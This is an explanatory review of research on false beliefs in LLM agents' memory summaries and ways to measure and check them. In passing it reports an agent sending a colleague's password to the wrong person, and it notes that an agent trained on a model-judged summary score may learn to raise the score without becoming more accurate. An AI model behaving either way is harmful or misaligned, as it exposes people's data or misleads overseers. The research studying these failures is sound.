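| Needed fact replaced by a plausible wrong value | 133 | 45% | 2% |

At the end of the conversation, 80% of the wrong values were still in memory despite later merging. In 97% of the wrong answers that followed from a wrong value, the agent quoted the altered record as its evidence, so an answer can cite the agent's notes correctly and still be wrong.

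A wrong value raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other record or picture supported the right answer, but by only 10 when one did. In a game, a false claim about a guard's old request resembles the first case, while a false claim about the player's position resembles the second.

Across all the kinds of error Jiang and colleagues tested, including failures to retrieve a record, 267 answers became wrong. When they restored the original fact, 209 of these became right again. Another 55 were chance changes or also occurred in the comparison, and three stayed wrong. This is strong evidence that the planted errors caused most of the wrong answers. The percentages would probably be lower for errors in general, because the researchers kept only edits they had confirmed would hide or change the needed fact.

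The agent was poor at finding wrong values on its own. When it wasn't told that its answer was wrong, it found no problem in two thirds of these cases. When it was told, it mostly blamed its own reasoning, because the record it had quoted appeared to support the answer.

### Errors that return and errors that clear

Deleting a false claim does not always remove its influence. In the small adventure, suppose someone deletes the sentence about the key and the shed after the search for oil. The log still contains the agent's 60 moves looking for oil and its reasons for making them. A model writing a new summary from this log could easily infer that the key opens the shed. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction, in which a mistaken lesson shapes the agent's actions and the record of those actions leads to the same lesson again.

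The researchers compared two ways of using lessons from earlier tasks. In both, the agent wrote guidance for its current task from records of past attempts. One version stored the guidance for later tasks, while the other discarded it and kept only the records. The tests used ALFWorld, the household text environment, and WebShop, a simulated online store. The table shows success rates on new tasks, averaged over three runs.

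| Model | Environment | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | WebShop | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding the guidance helped in all four cases. On ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout with stored guidance did no better than an agent with no memory, which scored 29.3%. These results do not prove that errors led to further errors, because fresh guidance is also better suited to the current task, and stored guidance can be correct but irrelevant. Earlier lessons linked to poor results were statistically associated with later lessons that were also linked to poor results. This is more direct evidence, but other differences between tasks might explain it.

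False entries can also disappear on their own. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) with a store of ten records about an invented fact, such as a figure for a company that does not exist. One record gave the true value, and the other nine gave the same false value, which differed from it by one digit. At each of 150 steps, the model saw eight records drawn at random, answered a plain question about the fact, and added its answer to the store. No records were removed during the test.

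Let $x$ be the share of false records, $n$ the number of records, and $\gamma(x)$ the probability that the model writes another false one. On average, a step changes the false share by

$$\frac{\gamma(x) - x}{n + 1}$$

The falsehood's share of the store tends to fall if the model repeats it less often than it appears there. With $x = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, for example, the first step lowers the share by about 0.009 on average. Runs differ widely, however, because a few early answers of one kind, true or false, make later answers of that kind more likely.

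In the first 15 runs, with five small models, the store cleared in eight, ending with at most 31% false records. In the other seven, most of the records remained false, and in six of those the share was above 90%. This recovery rate of about half came from only three random starting points per model, and the rate was much lower in a repeat with 220 runs. The store cleared in 39 of those, ended mostly false in 173, and finished in between in eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model, ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs.

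Prior knowledge made models less likely to repeat a false record. In the same researchers' tests with real facts from Wikidata, models shown only false records repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. For invented facts, they repeated it almost every time. Most game state is like an invented fact in this respect, because a model can't have learned in training where it dropped a lantern.

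Adding verified entries worked best early, before the false ones had multiplied. A filter that accepted only answers agreeing with the majority made things worse, and left every model with a store in which 99.3% of the entries were false. Agreement among an agent's entries is weak evidence that they are true when the agent copied them from one another.

The model in the experiment never received a new observation, so it had less chance to correct a false entry than an agent playing a game. A Pokémon agent with a false claim about a door can walk up to the door and check. But the store is easier to correct than a summary because the true record always stays in it. A summary can lose the truth altogether, and the agent can then recover it only from the log or the game.

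### Plans that work only on an imagined board

An agent that plans several moves ahead by predicting what each move will do depends on its own account of situations that have not happened yet. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, and the orders take effect together. A program that applies the rules exactly provided the true result.

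The researchers had models predict the board for five steps in a row. In one condition, the model received the true board before each prediction. In the other, it continued from its own last prediction. The table shows how well the predicted units matched the true ones at the fifth step, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | All orders known: true board | Own predictions | Only own orders known: true board | Own predictions |
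|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the game | 97.5 | 91.9 | 86.0 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the game | 97.9 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 55.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 91.7 | 65.7 | 85.9 | 52.8 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 96.4 | 83.4 | 86.6 | 53.9 |

When a model knew every player's orders, the rules fully determined the result, so the drop between the first two columns comes from errors in the model's own earlier predictions. GPT-6-Sol lost 13 points in five steps. The much larger drop in the last two columns also comes from not knowing what the other players would do, which the model could not have learned even from a perfect record of the past.

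These errors made plans look better than they were. In another test, an agent played against six opponents controlled by a fixed program, and succeeded if after ten phases it held at least as many supply centers as at the start. When the model simulating the game also had to generate the opponents' orders, the agent succeeded more often in most models' simulations than in the real game. The orders it chose in those simulations did far worse in the real game than orders it chose while playing the real game.

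Ni and colleagues also had the agent consider several possible moves and choose the one with the highest predicted gain. With more moves to choose from, the predicted gain rose but the real gain hardly changed. Picking the highest prediction favors moves that the model overrates.

This is mainly a failure to predict opponents, and it is only weak evidence about false summaries. It matters for an agent's notes when the agent records an imagined result in them. For example, if the agent predicts that "the attack on Munich will succeed" and its next summary shortens this to "Munich is ours", it will plan its next move from a board position that exists only in its notes.

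### Bad moves despite a correct belief

An agent may have the right information and not use it, so a bad move does not prove that it held a false belief. In Mt. Moon, viewers of Claude Plays Pokémon saw Claude write that it had thoroughly confirmed there was no passage through an eastern wall, then try the wall again the next time it saw it. Over a year later, Opus 4.7 had a note and a screenshot of a switch to the left of a boulder in Victory Road, but it still took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

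In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world where it had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole grid as text at every step and had no notes or history, so an old false entry could not explain its mistakes. In three illustrative cases, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose to move that way anyway.

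They also measured how far an action falls short of the best one according to the agent's own beliefs. Let $q$ be the agent's belief about which state $s$ it is in, $T(s,a)$ the state that follows action $a$, and $v$ the value the agent places on a state. The belief–action gap is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[v(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[v(T(s,a))\big]$$

The first term is the expected value of the best available action, and the second is that of the action the agent chose. A small gap means the action fits the agent's belief, whether or not the belief is true. In the small adventure, suppose the agent is 90% sure that the key opens the shed and 10% sure that it opens the trapdoor, and that opening the right one is worth 1. Trying the shed has an expected value of 0.9 and a gap of 0, although it will fail because the key actually opens the trapdoor. Trying the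 trapdoor would work, but it has an expected value of 0.1 and a gap of 0.8.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap between the model's actions and its beliefs fell from 0.467 when it had to act at once to 0.268 when it could reason first. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its values from its choices. After reasoning, the estimated values predicted the model's action in new states only 45.2% of the time.

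A simpler result doesn't depend on those estimates. The researchers interrupted the model while it was reasoning, asked which action it preferred, and separately asked it six questions about the current state. The preferred action changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of the six answers going from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good action to a bad one, all six answers were right before and after, so the questions detected no error about the state that could explain the worse choice.

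In the same study, Okcu and colleagues also found evidence that written text can override what a model sees. They combined the grid from one decision with part of the model's reasoning from another decision that had led to a different action. The model gave the action from the other decision an average probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where they cut the reasoning, and the action it had originally chosen for the grid 0.13 to 0.17. Adding even one sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct usually changed its preference. This happened every time when the model was less than 70% sure of the action it would eventually take, and in 62.5% of cases when it was at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases.

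The borrowed text was recent reasoning rather than an old summary, and the model was small. But the model mostly followed the text even though it could see the correct grid throughout. An agent with "the key opens the shed" in its summary has less evidence to check the claim against, because the game's reply that would refute it may be hundreds of moves back or may never have appeared.

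## Measuring the gap between the summary and the game

An evaluator can check a summary much more thoroughly than the agent can, because the evaluator keeps the whole log and can often read the game's true state. The evaluator splits the summary into claims, labels each one and counts the labels. The result depends heavily on how the evaluator splits the text and what counts as true.

### Reading the true state

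For Pokémon, an evaluator can read the emulator's memory, which holds the player's position, items and party, and markers for completed events. The Gemini harness already gives the model some of this data, and an evaluator can record the rest without showing it to the agent. For Pac-Man or chess, the game engine provides the true state. For text adventures, researchers often use TextWorld, a program that generates small games and keeps a full description of their rooms, doors and objects.

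The evaluator should save the state at the moment the agent writes its summary. If a door closes between the summary and the save, a correct claim that the door is open will look false.

The evaluator cannot check every claim against the saved state. "I have already tried the east exit" is about the past, so the evaluator needs the log. "The guard wants a drink" depends on the game's script, so the evaluator needs the code or a reliable walkthrough. "The cave is dangerous" may be too vague to label.

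### Splitting a summary into claims

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split an agent's account of a TextWorld game into claims. Each claim has a subject, a statement about it and a degree of certainty, such as "key, on the table in the library, probable".

When a summary is split into separate claims, each claim has to keep the degree of certainty the agent expressed. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims. Suppose the agent in the small adventure writes "the rusty key may open the shed, not tried yet", and the evaluator's program extracts "the rusty key opens the shed". The evaluator will then blame the agent for a claim it never made.

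The score also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the summary into claims. The summary written after step 6 contains six claims, and the log supports three of them, or 50%. If the evaluator merges claims 4 and 5 into "the trapdoor is open and a cellar lies below it", the log supports three of five, or 60%. If the evaluator instead splits "the Garden is east of the Hall" into three claims (the Garden exists, the Hall exists, and one is east of the other), the log supports five of eight, or 63%. The summary is the same in all three cases, so scores are comparable only if the evaluator splits every summary by the same rule.

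Asking a fixed set of questions avoids this problem. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) describes a quiz about TextWorld games in which the model must reply "non-answerable" if the text it was given does not settle the question. Without that option, the model would have to guess, and a lucky guess would look like knowledge. A quiz can still overrate a summary of a famous game, because the model may answer from what it learned in training.

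### What the agent could know and what is true

Liu and colleagues argue that measuring hallucination requires specifying a reference world, which determines what is true; a view, which is the part of that world available to the model; and a conflict policy, which is a rule for what to believe when sources disagree. For a game, the policy might give the agent's own observations priority over what characters say, and recent observations priority over old ones.

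A state summary can be checked against either the log or the game. Suppose, as before, that the rusty key fits the trapdoor, not the shed, and that there is a cellar below.

| Claim | According to the log | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I am in the Garden. | Supported | True |
| 2. I hold the rusty key. | Supported | True |
| 3. The Garden is east of the Hall. | Supported | True |
| 4. The trapdoor is open. | Contradicted | False |
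| 5. A cellar lies below the trapdoor. | Unverified | True |
| 6. The key opens the shed. | Unverified | False |

The log supports three of the six claims, contradicts one and leaves two unverified. In the game, four are true and two are false. The one true claim that the log doesn't support is the agent's guess about the cellar.

Checking a summary against the log measures how well the agent keeps records. This is the fairer way to compare summarisers, because it does not penalise them for changes the agent never saw. Checking the summary against the game counts all errors, whatever their cause, so it measures how far the agent can rely on the summary.

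Using both also helps a developer decide what to fix. A contradicted claim suggests a fault in how the agent reads or summarises. The agent may need to look again if a claim is supported but false, or test the claim if it is unverified.

### Precision and recall

Two standard measures summarise the labels. Precision is the share of claims that are supported, and recall is the share of important facts that the summary contains:

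$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{facts captured}}{\text{facts worth recording}}$$

For the small adventure, a reasonable list of facts worth recording after step 6 has six entries:

- The agent is in the Garden.
- It holds the rusty key.
- The Kitchen is north of the Hall.
- The Garden is east of the Hall.
- The trapdoor is locked.
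- The shed is closed.

The original summary captures the first, second and fourth facts, so its precision and recall are both 0.5. The error about the trapdoor lowers both scores because the summary contains a contradicted claim and lacks the correct fact.

Precision alone is easy to raise by writing less, as two alternative summaries show.

| Summary | Supported claims | Precision | Facts captured | Recall |
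|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original six claims | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| "I am in the Garden. I hold the rusty key." | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |
| "I have visited three places. I have found an item." | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0 of 6 | 0.00 |

The last summary is entirely true but nearly useless for choosing the next move. Recall has the opposite weakness, because an agent could get a perfect score by copying the whole log. Comparisons are therefore most informative between summaries of similar length.

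Recall also depends on who writes the list of facts and when. In *CompAct-Bench*, GPT-5.6-Sol listed what the agent needed at each cut. If the evaluator writes the list after the game ends, the list will favor facts that turned out to matter, some of which may have looked trivial at the time of the summary. A list written at the same time as the summary is fairer to the summariser but may include many facts the agent never uses.

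### Scoring a single update

Precision and recall describe a finished summary. For an agent that revises its account after every move, an evaluator can also score each revision. Agent-BRACE, an agent that attaches a degree of certainty to every claim in its account, received such a score as part of its training. Singh and colleagues define it as follows:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{new facts captured}}{\text{new facts captured} + \text{new facts missing}}$$

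$$\text{staleness} = \frac{\text{stale claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$\text{score} = \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{staleness})$$

A fact is new if the latest observation reveals it, and a new fact counts as missing if the revised summary omits it or gets it wrong. An old claim counts as stale if the latest observation contradicts it.

Suppose the agent in the small adventure finally tries the key on the trapdoor, and the game replies, "The trapdoor opens onto a ladder. The key snaps in the lock." The agent writes a new account with eight claims. It records the open trapdoor and the ladder, but still says that it holds an intact key. It has captured two new facts and missed one, and one of its eight claims is stale:

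$$\frac{2}{2+1} \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{8}\right) \approx 0.58$$

The broken key lowers the score twice, once as a missing fact and once as a stale claim.

Under this formula, adding invented claims raises the score, because they increase the total number of claims without being stale. With eight invented claims about the cellar, the same account would score 0.63. The version of the formula in the evaluator's prompt also sets coverage to 0 when an observation contains nothing new, so even a perfect account would then score 0.

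Agent-BRACE's training included a second score that should detect invented claims, because it compares each claim with the true state of the game. A claim earns one point if it is true and suitably certain, half a point if it is true but its certainty is badly wrong, and nothing if it is false. The score leaves out claims that the game data cannot settle. In the original summary of the small adventure, the three supported claims would earn a point each. The claim about the cellar would earn half a point, because the summary states a correct guess as a certainty. The total is 3.5 out of 6, which is 0.58 again, by coincidence.

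A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, does the counting for both scores. For the update score, its input is only the previous account, the new observation and the new account. If the previous account had already dropped the fact that a door was locked, the model cannot detect the omission. It may also miscount, or treat one fact as two. An agent trained on the score may learn to write accounts that score higher with this model, whether or not they are more accurate.

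Removing both scores from training lowered Agent-BRACE's average success rate from 79.3% to 75.3%. The rate fell in two kinds of game but rose from 69% to 82% in cooking games, so training for better-scoring accounts did not improve play in every kind of game.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliable such judgements are by having three models judge 160 agent actions and comparing their verdicts with human labels. The models agreed with the human labels in 76% to 77% of cases. When one of them, o4-mini, judged the actions again with some randomness in its answers, it matched its earlier verdicts in 82% of cases in one run and 85% in another. These were 2025 models judging actions rather than claims, so the error rate for summaries today could be quite different. But if it is also near a quarter, a difference of a few percentage points between two agents would mean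 little.

Ordinary code can avoid the problem by checking claims about positions, items and doors, if both the claims and the game's data are in a fixed format. A model then has to judge only the remaining claims, and people can check a sample of its verdicts.

### Scoring beliefs with probabilities

Counting labels gives every false claim the same weight, whether the agent is certain of it or only 55% sure. If the summary includes probabilities, an evaluator can take the agent's confidence into account in the score. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026), for example, describes a program that keeps a probability for each possible state of the world, given everything the agent has done and observed.

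The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome. Suppose an agent gives room $i$ the probability $p_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the room it is actually in and 0 for the others. The negative log-likelihood depends only on the probability given to the true room:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \text{NLL} = -\ln p_{\text{true}}$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose there are four rooms, and the agent puts a probability of 0.7 on a wrong one and 0.1 on each of the others, including the right one. Its Brier score is

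$$0.7^2 + (0.1 - 1)^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 1.32$$

and its negative log-likelihood is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$. The table compares this with other beliefs.

| Belief about the room | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Certain and right | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 on the right room, 0.1 on each of the others | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 on every room | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| 0.7 on a wrong room, 0.1 on each of the others | 1.32 | 2.30 |
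| Certain and wrong | 2 | Infinite |

A confident false map scores worse than no map, which corresponds to spreading the probability evenly across the rooms. Confidence can still improve the score. Under the Brier score, putting 0.7 on one room beats the even spread on average if that room is right more than 47.5% of the time. Putting all the probability on one room beats it only if that room is right more than 62.5% of the time. Under the negative log-likelihood, a single error made with complete certainty makes the average infinite.

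If a summary includes "I am in the Garden" without a probability, an evaluator can assign the claim a probability of 1, because the agent is likely to treat it as certain, or prompt the model for a probability. The second method may measure uncertainty in the model that is missing from the summary.

Agent-BRACE's account uses words such as "confirmed", "probable" and "unknown", which Singh and colleagues converted into probabilities. They scored each claim separately as $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the probability and $y$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Giving every claim a probability of 50% would score 0.25. Agent-BRACE's score improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14. Both scores are worse than the 50% baseline, although the paper describes them as well below 0.25.

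Much of this may come from the conversion, which turned "unknown" into a probability of 0 although the agent's instructions define the word as having no evidence. The judging model found that 68% of the claims marked "unknown" in the first few steps were true. With a probability of 0, those claims have an average Brier score of 0.68, whereas a probability of 0.5 would give 0.25. The words at the other end of the scale were more reliable, and the same model judged at least 95% of "confirmed" claims to be true.

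### Testing models in simulated worlds

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that does not need a judging model, because a program can mark every answer. It uses grid worlds, chess positions and records of command-line work. A model reads what an agent has seen and answers questions about the world. In the grid worlds, the correct answers come from the simulator. The table shows the share of wrong answers in the grid worlds for four of the 15 model versions tested.

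| Question about | GPT-5.5, with reasoning | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is visible now | 0.4% | 3.7% | 10.0% | 34.9% |
| Earlier observations | 5.9% | 3.8% | 17.2% | 39.0% |
| Causes and effects | 25.3% | 20.1% | 29.0% | 30.9% |
| Things the agent may not be able to know | 0.1% | 3.4% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| Several of these combined | 2.7% | 4.6% | 11.3% | 28.7% |

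The stronger models rarely misread the current observation but were often wrong about what an action would cause. They also usually recognized when the grid world gave them too little information. They were less reliable on the command-line records, which were about 30,000 to 60,000 characters long, and GPT-5.5 wrongly answered 23.1% of the questions there that test whether the evidence is sufficient. A low rate of unfounded claims in a small game may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in a long one.

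Liu and colleagues also report that models consistently trust written claims over direct observation. In one level, a river carries objects along while a notice board still lists their starting positions. Models tended to repeat the listed positions instead of working out where the objects had drifted, as an agent might repeat an outdated summary. In another level, a signpost has three false claims about a room the agent can see, and even strong models partly accepted them.

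In the most surprising example from Liu and colleagues, a notice board correctly explains a mechanism in which each effect is permanent once triggered. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 42.0% of the questions wrongly with the board and 28.4% without it. Trusting the board should have helped, so this result is weak evidence that models trust text too much. The researchers suggest that written rules, accurate or not, can disrupt a model's own reasoning about causes.

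The chess test is a cleaner comparison. Each model received a correct text diagram of the board, sometimes with a one-line code for the same position that wrongly swapped two pieces. Adding the faulty code raised GPT-5.5's error rate from 0.3% to 4.0%, and that of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, from 2.0% to 6.0%. Some weaker models, though, made fewer errors with the faulty code.

False text can therefore mislead a model even when the correct state is in view, as in Okcu and colleagues' grid world. The results do not show how often agents write false notes, because the benchmark supplies the text. A model can also perform differently when it answers questions while playing than when it answers them about a finished record. Liu and colleagues found that moving through the grid world often reduced errors for reasoning models, but could increase them in tasks that relied on memory.

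### Comparing beliefs under different harnesses

Summaries from the same model can differ because different harnesses show the model different information. Suppose the model tries to open a locked trapdoor. One harness passes on the game's reply, "It is locked", while another reports only that the command failed. With the second message, the model may treat the failure as a wording error and never record that the trapdoor is locked.

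Yi and Song (2027) measured this effect in coding tasks in *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents*. They kept the task, model and random seed the same across six harnesses. One harness showed everything, while others, for example, blocked risky commands or skipped expensive checks. The model then described the state of the task and predicted how its own beliefs would develop over several imagined steps.

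The researchers combined the differences between two such beliefs into a score from 0 to 1. In the longest experiment, beliefs under the other five harnesses differed from those under the harness that showed everything by an average of about 0.37 to 0.49. Most of this difference was present from the start, and it didn't grow steadily as the model imagined more steps, up to 20.

These figures partly reflect differences in wording. In the longest experiment, the measure of disagreement about the next action was at its maximum at every length, but it was much lower when Yi and Song sorted the actions into six broad categories. They then divided 840 pairs of beliefs into quarters by how much the two beliefs differed on progress, causes of failure and numerical forecasts. The recommended actions fell into different categories in 28.0% of pairs in the most similar quarter and 59.5% in the least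 similar quarter. This is an association, and the beliefs and recommendations came from the same model answers.

The study compares beliefs with each other and not with the truth, so if two harnesses led a model to the same false belief, that would count as perfect agreement. Yi and Song also merged the beliefs from different harnesses by voting and averaging. This reduced the differences slightly, but it doesn't show that the merged beliefs were more accurate. For a Pokémon agent, an evaluator could test their accuracy by checking the accounts from both harnesses against the emulator's memory.

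### Inferring false beliefs from actions

Some evaluations check only the agent's actions. MIRAGE-Bench, which is unrelated to the MIRAGE tasks with planted errors, tests agents that work with websites, office software and code. Zhang, Sun and colleagues look for actions that conflict with the agent's instructions, its past actions or its current observations. They stop a recorded run just before a point where errors are likely and ask each model for the next action, so every model faces the same situation.

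In one case, an agent has to send messages to two colleagues. It tries to open the conversation with the second, but the click fails and the screen still shows the first conversation. The agent assumes the click worked and sends the second colleague's password to the first. This is the same mistake as in claim 4 of the small adventure.

Among models that completed the test, the rate of hallucinated actions ranged from 29.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44.2% for Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers chose the moments because they were risky, so these rates do not apply to ordinary steps. The models are also old, and o4-mini judged which actions were hallucinated, with the error rate described above.

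Zhang, Sun and colleagues do not count every wrong action as hallucinated, since an agent may not know the software or may plan badly. Their judge reads the agent's stated reasoning along with the action, which helps tell these cases apart.

A count of invalid moves doesn't make this distinction. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro play FLUX, a game with a row of five numbers. On each turn, a player doubles or halves one number, and a number that reaches zero disappears. They report an invalid-move rate of 9.7% and interpret it as a sign that the models lost track of the game. The rate appears to be a share of games, because it and the two sides' win rates add up to 100%.

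The count also combines replies in the wrong format with moves that refer to a position outside the row. A formatting mistake is not evidence of what the model believes. Even a move outside the row is hard to interpret, because the harness showed the current row on every turn, and the model may have misread or ignored it without having a false memory.

In an exploration game, a failed move can be useful. The agent in the small adventure tried to open the trapdoor and learned that it was locked. Repeating that command when nothing had changed would more likely be a mistake, so counting repeated failures is more informative than counting all failures.

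Many false beliefs lead only to legal moves. The agent that searches the forest for oil makes 60 legal moves because of one false claim. Pokémon accepts almost any button press, so an agent can walk around the wrong city for days without making an illegal move. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar case in a household text game, where a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters had to find a watch and put it on a safe. The model went to shelves 1 to 12 in order, opened two cabinets and the safe, then went to all twelve shelves again, which the game allows, and failed the task. An evaluator could find out whether the model had lost track or had just run out of ideas by asking it, before the second round, which shelves it had already searched.

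## Checking claims against the log and the game

The agent that visited the same twelve shelves twice could have noticed the repetition during the game, because its log contained every earlier visit. An agent can't read the game's true state as an evaluator can, but it can check the claims it has written. It can look for a recorded observation that supports a claim (a log check), or take an action whose result would differ if the claim were false (a game check).

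### What each check can find

| Problem with the claim | Log check | Game check |
|---|---|---|
| The log contradicts it. | Finds the error | Finds the error if the agent tries the action again |
| Nothing in the log supports it. | Shows that the claim is unverified, but not whether it is true | Settles the claim if a test is possible |
| The game changed out of sight. | Passes the stale claim | Finds the error if the agent goes back and looks |
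| It repeats a misread screen. | Passes the claim if the log holds only the model's reading | Finds the error if the result depends on the misread detail |
| It repeats a character's lie. | Passes the claim | Finds the error if acting on the lie fails |

A log check uses model calls but no game moves, so an agent can run one on every entry in its summary. The check needs the original observations, so it is convenient to run it at compaction, before the harness replaces the history.

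A game check costs moves and may change the game. A key can break in a lock, and a failed attack can kill the player. If the test is conclusive, it saves moves on average when

$$c < p \times L$$

where $c$ is the number of moves the test takes, $p$ is the probability that the claim is false, and $L$ is the number of moves the agent would waste by relying on it. In the small adventure, the agent was 90% sure that the key opened the shed and later spent 60 moves looking for oil. A test would therefore have been worth up to $0.1 \times 60 = 6$ moves, and trying the key took one. If the agent had been ten moves from the shed with no other reason to go there, the test would not have been worth the walk.

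### Removing entries that have no source

Min and Chen designed a log check called Source-Judged Compaction after studying the instructions that summarisers receive. They collected 29 compaction prompts from agent systems, including Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Of these, 18 ask for the decisions made, 17 ask for the remaining work, and 21 ask for at least one of the two. The survey leaves out systems with unpublished prompts, such as Claude Code.

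They then examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote while working in AppWorld, an environment of simulated apps. The summary prompt came from OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and specified five sections.

| Section of the summary | Entries | No source found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
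| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

The percentages are upper bounds, because the model that labelled the entries often missed existing sources. Despite these errors, the labels show that summaries recorded facts from the environment fairly well and that most unsupported entries were about what to do next.

Source-Judged Compaction works as follows:

1. The usual summariser writes a summary with one entry per line.
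2. A program searches the environment's outputs for passages that share words with each entry.
3. A judge reads the entries, these passages, the previous summary, the latest exchange and the task instruction. It gives each entry a probability that it contains information from an environment output or the previous summary.
4. The program deletes every entry with a probability below 0.5 and keeps the others word for word.

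The judge is Jev, a model that returns probabilities rather than text. The check has to run at every compaction because the summariser kept writing new unsupported decisions and to-dos. Only about a fifth of them carried over into the next summary, but each summary contained about four.

In one task, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, except that they had not meditated today. The log recorded each habit as yes or no, so the agent should have changed meditation to "no". The summary instead recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line. The agent failed in two of three runs. When the method removed this entry, it went back to the user's instruction and succeeded in all three.

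Min and Chen tested the method on 168 AppWorld tasks and 95 OfficeBench tasks, which involve documents, spreadsheets and email. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs. In the last column, the summariser's own model replaced Jev as the judge.

| Tasks and agent | Full history | Ordinary summary | Checked by Jev | Checked by the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
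| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% | 75.6% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% | 60.0% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 70.5% |

Checking with Jev helped in all four settings. The average success rate over single runs improved less, rising by 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points in three settings and falling by 1.0 point in the fourth. The judge cost less than 0.2 cents per task, and the agent and summariser together used slightly fewer tokens because the summaries were shorter.

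The method also removes good entries. In a sample of 300 decisions and to-dos, Jev kept only 64.2% of those that had a source. On one AppWorld task, it deleted a note that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna worked out this restriction again from the task instruction, but MiniMax-M3 failed in two of three runs.

In the same sample, supported entries were correct only slightly more often than unsupported ones (92.2% versus 90.6%). The benefit may therefore come less from removing errors than from sending the agent back to the original instruction, as in the habit log. This would limit its value in games, because AppWorld's instruction states the whole task and always stays in view, whereas the instruction to finish Pokémon doesn't include details such as what a guard wants.

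This check would have two more problems in a game harness. It accepts the previous summary as a source, so a false entry that passes once can count as its own support in later checks. It also deletes guesses instead of marking them as guesses, so it would probably remove claim 5, about the cellar, which is useful and happens to be true.

### Comparing a summary with the agent's next steps

Deleting entries cannot restore a missing fact. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, found that omissions accounted for about 90% of the failures caused by compaction in their browsing and coding tasks. Their method finds some of them by letting the agent keep working while the summariser writes:

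1. When the history reaches a set length, the summariser starts. The agent continues with the full history.
2. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken a few more steps, on average 2.1 in browsing tasks and 3.7 in coding tasks.
3. A judge checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps relied on and supports the same plan.
4. If the summary scores at least 7 out of 10, the agent continues from it and the new steps. Otherwise, the harness first repairs the summary using the judge's diagnosis and the agent's recent steps.

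In one coding task, the agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone, but the instruction in the summary was to remove the function everywhere. The judge could detect the mistake because an agent with the full history would have moved on to testing, which does not fit this summary.

The baseline was ordinary compaction, where the agent waits for the summary and always accepts it. The table shows the range of success rates when compaction started at three history lengths.

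| Tasks | Agent | Ordinary compaction | Slipstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Qwen3.5-9B | 20.4–23.4% | 29.2–30.8% |
| Coding | Seed-OSS-36B | 29.6–38.0% | 35.8–40.6% |
| Browsing | Qwen3.5-9B | 52.7–55.3% | 57.3–58.0% |
| Browsing | Seed-OSS-36B | 46.7–52.0% | 48.7–53.3% |

At the same history length, accuracy rose by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Tasks also took 11.3% to 39.7% less time, because the agent no longer waited for the summariser. In a coding test with Qwen3.5-9B, letting the agent keep working during summarisation, with no judge checking the summaries, produced most of the time reduction but hardly changed accuracy, so the accuracy gain came from the check. The judge rejected 5.4% to 8.5% of summaries in coding and 1.0% to 3.5% in browsing.

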